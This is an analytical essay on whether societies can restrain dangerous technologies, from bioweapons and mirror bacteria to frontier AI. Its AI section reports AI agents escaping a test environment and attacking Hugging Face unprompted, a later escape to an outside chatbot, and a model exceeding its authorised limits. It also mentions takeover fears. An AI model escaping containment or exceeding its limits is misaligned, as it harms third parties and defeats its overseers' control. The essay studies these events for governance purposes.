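President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought germs were slow and unpredictable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. They also feared that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help weaker countries. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned developing, making or keeping such weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapon, and it now has nearly 190 members.

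The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* that the convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Matthew Meselson and colleagues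 later mapped the Sverdlovsk victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox and donated vaccine to it. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, the country also produced the virus by the ton as a weapon.

States spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats, because vaccine plants and weapons plants look much alike, and could expose commercial secrets. Open possession of biological weapons has become unacceptable, and no government now admits to having them. But the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of keeping programmes, and the convention gives no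 assurance that secret possession has ended.

### Genome editing and mirror bacteria

Restraint may be easier before anyone has built an industry or an arsenal around a technology. Collingridge observed that a technology is easiest to change at this early stage. Two recent cases come from biology.

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on to descendants. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists concluded that it would be irresponsible to try this until it was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors could already prevent him from passing it on. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and He Jiankui could not rule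 out harmful changes elsewhere in the girls' DNA.

Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui's experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited heritable genome editing, five of them with exceptions, and that they found none that expressly permitted it. Nobody had negotiated a treaty. Countries give up little by prohibiting it at present, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can instead have doctors test their embryos and implant a healthy one.

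States would forgo more by banning embryo editing if it became safe and could reduce the risk of common diseases, as some geneticists hope. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium. That year several American start-ups said they would work on embryo editing, and one, Preventive, announced it had raised $30 million. It said it would first investigate whether editing could be made safe.

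Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, as a left glove is of a right one. Their proteins, for example, would be built from right-handed amino acids instead of the left-handed ones that all known organisms use. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread unchecked. They thought making one would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

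Some of the 38 had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her work towards one. Scientists discussed the danger at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Scientists disagree about where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, could help to produce long-lasting drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* complained that the international community still had no plan to deal with the risk.

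### Conditions for restraint

The table compares the cases on the conditions that seem to matter most.

| | Who must hold back | Visibility of harm | Substitutes | Verification | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A few large producers at first, later every country | High: satellites measure the hole every year | Good for most uses | Strong: the air reveals large-scale production | Small savings |
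| Nuclear weapons | About thirty states that considered them | High since 1945 | Alliances, for some states | Moderate: inspectors and satellites | Possibly survival |
| Biological weapons | Any state with modern laboratories | Low: programmes are secret | Other weapons | Almost none | Uncertain |
| Heritable editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Low: harm may take years to appear | Embryo testing, for most couples | Weak: mostly reports by colleagues | Fame or profit now, perhaps healthier children later |
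| Mirror bacteria | Few laboratories now, more later | None before a release | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Little so far | Almost none for a sane actor |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially as several of the conditions were favourable together for CFCs. But the nuclear case shows that visible harm is not enough to make states give up a weapon, since they built tens of thousands of bombs after seeing what happened to Hiroshima. The Soviet germ programme shows that states may also keep a weapon that seems to offer little gain when nobody can check whether others have given it up. Soviet leaders reportedly doubted that the Americans had really stopped, so each side's secrecy gave the other a reason to continue.

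The number of actors matters most when a single one can do all the damage. Suppose each laboratory able to make a mirror bacterium has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With 10 such laboratories, the chance that at least one makes it is about 1 percent a year. With 1,000, it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The harm from CFCs, by contrast, depends on how much is emitted. Illegal emissions of CFC-11 after 2012 were less than 4 percent of peak world emissions and did correspondingly little harm. A treaty that most countries mostly obey can therefore protect the ozone layer, but it may give no protection against an organism that spreads by itself.

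### Grace's list and the problem of selection

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, argues that people often decline to pursue valuable technologies. Her examples in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. She wrote the essay to challenge the assumption that nobody can slow down a technology that offers large rewards. Heritable gene editing supports her argument especially well, because countries have avoided it without a formal agreement even though it might eventually make them more competitive.

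In one of her medical examples, restraint seems to have done harm. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines made from group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban followed an early trial that appeared to cause rheumatic fever. But it is hard to know how much harm the ban did, because no such vaccine has reached the market in the two decades since it ended.

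The same doubt applies to much of the list. Grace remarks that biological and chemical weapons may not be very useful. If states mostly give up things they do not want, their successes are weak evidence that they would give up technologies they want badly. Suppose ten technologies of little value each have a 60 percent chance of being restrained, and ten of great value each have a 10 percent chance. We would expect seven successes, six of them among the technologies of little value. Someone who looked only at the successes would be far too hopeful about restraining the next valuable technology.

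The ozone treaty has also been selective about what it eliminates. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), aircraft still carry halon 1301, an ozone-depleting gas used to put out fires, because nothing else works as well. Nitrous oxide also destroys ozone, but much of it comes from fertilised soil, and the treaty does not limit it. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed only asking for more information about nitrous oxide. It withdrew the proposal at once, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates still had a heated debate.

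However, giving up a technology can look easy afterwards because people worked to make it easy. In the 1980s an industry group warned that Americans owned $135 billion worth of equipment that depended on CFCs. The phase-out seems easy now that companies have developed replacements, but they did much of that work because they expected regulation. Drago made a similar point about renewable energy. Some successes can also go uncounted, because nobody keeps a list of technologies that people abandoned before anyone could learn what they were worth.

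Many governments that could have built nuclear weapons did not, including some with dangerous neighbours, and this is the best evidence that states can forgo something they value. But the most powerful states kept theirs, and nobody has yet persuaded all the leading powers to give up a weapon that each thought essential to its security.

### Whether restraint changed the long run

The Montreal Protocol has probably prevented great harm in this century and the next, but its effects may not last for millennia. CFC-12 stays in the air for a little over a hundred years on average. If states had waited another fifty years and then stopped emitting CFC-12, less than 1 percent of the gas then in the air would have remained five centuries later. The ozone layer would have recovered, though many people and perhaps some species would have died in the meantime. The treaty changed the very long run only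 if a damaged ozone layer would have caused something irreversible, such as the collapse of civilisation, and nobody knows how likely that was.

Nuclear arms control has mostly given humanity more time. Destroying a warhead does not destroy the knowledge of how to build another, and the limits on American and Russian arsenals lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. But extra time can matter a great deal. If the risk of a catastrophic nuclear war were 1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of getting through a century without one. Halving the risk would raise that to 61 percent. Arms control may already have changed the long run by preventing a war from which civilisation would never have recovered, though we cannot tell whether it did.

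The Baruch Plan might have changed more, because it would have created an agency that owned every uranium mine and could punish any state. That would have been a step towards what Bostrom calls a singleton, with the dangers as well as the benefits he describes.

Advances in biology make older choices easier to undo. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. People could probably now recreate smallpox too, so its eradication, the clearest example of humanity successfully steering its future, may last only as long as no one does so.

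A ban on mirror bacteria would face the same difficulty. It requires little sacrifice today, when nobody can make them, but it would have to last for as long as people can do advanced biology, even as the necessary tools become cheaper and more common. Even a delay of a few decades would give biologists time to look for ways to detect and kill such bacteria, in line with the principle of differential technology development.

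## Whether the development of AI is being steered

Unlike mirror bacteria, advanced AI already generates large revenues, and the American and Chinese governments both want to lead in it. Anyone who wants to slow or redirect it is therefore asking others to give up something valuable. Steering AI, like steering any other technology, takes foresight, a shared preference, coordination and the power to make the result last.

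### How far ahead AI companies can see

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, though nobody had asked them to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a September essay by Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gives this as one of two reasons for the whole industry to slow down. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their more capable successors. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar aims but greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

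Like other conditional forecasts, this one will be hard to score. If no swarm has taken over the internet by September 2027, Amodei may have been wrong, or companies may have acted on the warning.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk.

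Companies have trouble foreseeing what their own systems will do even a few weeks ahead. After the July attack, OpenAI removed some of the connections a model might use to reach the internet during training or testing. In September another model still got out and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI also had teams of agents look for escape routes, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

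In a January essay reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei described the coming of superhuman AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. These views are consistent, since he agrees with Barnett and colleagues that powerful AI is coming but disagrees that people have little left to choose.

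### Who wants a slower pace

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" by the time it appeared in July. Amodei's September essay then proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
- Companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
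- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and President Trump refused to restrain AI. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies also had commercial reasons to keep going. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had put off its sale.

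Even those who want to slow down mostly do not want to stop. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but these are separate objections. If a pause would be good provided everyone joined, the companies face a collective action problem that a treaty could solve. If it would be bad even then, they are going ahead because they want to, and a treaty would not change their minds. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei which he believes, and presumes that he would oppose a full pause even if everyone joined. Two of Amodei's reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would also apply to a worldwide pause.

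On the day Amodei's second essay was published, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a proposal that comes closer to choosing a long-run trajectory. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they think people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

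They would measure AI's progress partly by its perplexity, which is

e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability a model gave to each word that actually came next in a text. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. One that always gave it 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, so a lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports. Altman and Brockman also do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

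### Pauses after accidents, and a delay without one

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that stops alone may let a less careful rival overtake it, so a pledge to pause is hardest to keep when rivals are close.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new safeguards to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.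 It also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests this model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits.

These were mostly reactions to particular failures rather than decisions about how far AI should be developed. OpenAI restarted once it had repaired the faults it found. The one change it kept was to train its most advanced models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

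Anthropic's recent delay is better evidence of steering. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects are continuing, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes, so the company will probably lose less than six weeks of progress.

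Google appears not to have slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, though the article is a repost on a minor website. It also quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be 60 percent of a ten-week lead.

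### A speed limit on self-improvement

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research that would make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

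A wait makes more difference as AI research gets faster. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if it could start work on each one only after the wait for the previous one had ended.

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

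If a generation of models takes four months to build, a 14-day wait hardly matters. If AI cut the build time to ten days, a 60-day wait would prevent about six out of every seven generations. In practice the effect would be smaller, because a company could make each generation a bigger improvement or keep working with its previous model while it waited.

A company that ignored the 60-day wait could build seven generations for every one built by a rival that observed it. Few companies could accept that disadvantage for long, which is a good reason to put the wait into law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that Anthropic's measures are experiments and not permanent commitments.

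### Accords and laws

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). They promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of each board review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies meet these dates, but a company could pass every audit without slowing its development of AI.

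The United States and China agreed in September to begin a dialogue on superintelligence by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent described no way of checking whether either side complies, and military software is much easier to hide than missiles.

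On the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two governments therefore agree on avoiding some accidents, but not on jointly governing AI's development.

AI developers already face some binding laws. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models there to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, or face penalties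 of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois also has binding rules on AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

| Measure | Who is bound | For how long | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | 11 days | None |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | At least six weeks | None |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic | 14 days per model, as a trial | None |
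| White House accord | Six companies | Unspecified | None |
| US–China understanding | Two governments | Unspecified | None |
| EU AI Act | Companies selling powerful models in the EU | Until repealed | Up to 3% of sales, or withdrawal |
| California's law | Large developers | Until repealed | Up to $1 million per violation |

The measures with penalties are also likely to last longest, but they do not limit how fast AI advances. The EU has banned a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. This is a collective choice about the direction of AI, though only for Europe.

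The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that even Amodei's plan for democracies to coordinate would leave out too many countries. It proposes giving the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy, working alongside the United Nations. Such a body might be fairer, but the United States and China would have to accept its decisions.

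### AI as a mediator

AI might itself make such agreements easier. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, many of whom discussed political questions in small groups. Each member wrote down an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements the group might accept. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the program chose one by applying a voting rule to these predictions. Members then criticised the statement, and the AI revised it.

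Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. After the discussions, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided question. The researchers got similar results with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, though a replication by another team would be stronger evidence.

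The effect is modest, and the human mediators were participants with no professional training. The participants also had little at stake. Governments negotiating over AI may have secrets to protect and reasons to break their promises, which are the obstacles to agreement that Fearon identified, and a well-written statement removes neither. Whoever designs the mediator also has some power over the result, much like a chairperson who sets the order of votes, because the design affects which drafts people see and how the program combines their preferences.

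### AI as an inspector

Two rival companies might let an AI system inspect their training records, report only whether each had kept to an agreed limit, and then delete everything else it had learned. This could protect trade secrets better than using a human inspector, who cannot forget them on request. However, both companies would have to trust the system, and it could contain a hidden flaw like the one in the prize-winning warhead inspection software.

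AI could also make verification harder by weakening the cryptography that some proposals rely on. In November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, on which two major standards depend. The White House says recent discoveries of this type do not pose an immediate and widespread threat. But a verification scheme meant to last for decades would have to withstand whatever later models discover.

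### Speed and power

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Commission could not fine the makers of such models until more than five years after the proposal. AI may help officials draft laws and forecast their effects faster, but people would still need time to understand and debate the laws.

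Faster progress could intensify competition too, because a lead of a few months would be worth more. Kulveit and colleagues warn of gradual disempowerment, in which AI that replaces workers and soldiers could leave fewer people with any influence over the result.

Restraining AI might also concentrate power. Freedom Bunker reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei would let officials stop a model but doesn't explain how to keep those officials in check. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small firms would be exempt for now, but a newcomer would have to comply once it became a serious rival.

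### Has steering begun?

People who think steering has begun can point to how quickly one proposal spread. Amodei called for outside evaluators in September, OpenAI promised to match him, Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and the White House accord calls for outside auditors. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few recruits mention it. Small voluntary steps can also lead to larger ones. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans nine years before countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

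This evidence comes largely from the companies themselves. Thezvi says they have not given evaluators all the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. The companies have also agreed on little beyond going more slowly and carefully, which does not settle where civilisation should end up.

Others think competition still determines how fast AI develops. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and Anthropic's waiting period is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it wants the law to require. Holding back may also have harmed the companies less than it seems. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently did not think the delay would do the company much harm. As with the technologies that states have given up, restraint that sacrifices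 little is weak evidence of what companies would do if they had much more to lose.

Companies also cannot easily solve the problem by themselves. A private agreement to slow down could break competition law. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support, but the US administration opposes slowing AI down.

The record so far fits the second reading better, because no measure is known to have forced a company to slow down. Anthropic will face a harder test in January. If it is still not satisfied with its safeguards, it will have to either extend its delay while rivals release new models or start training anyway.
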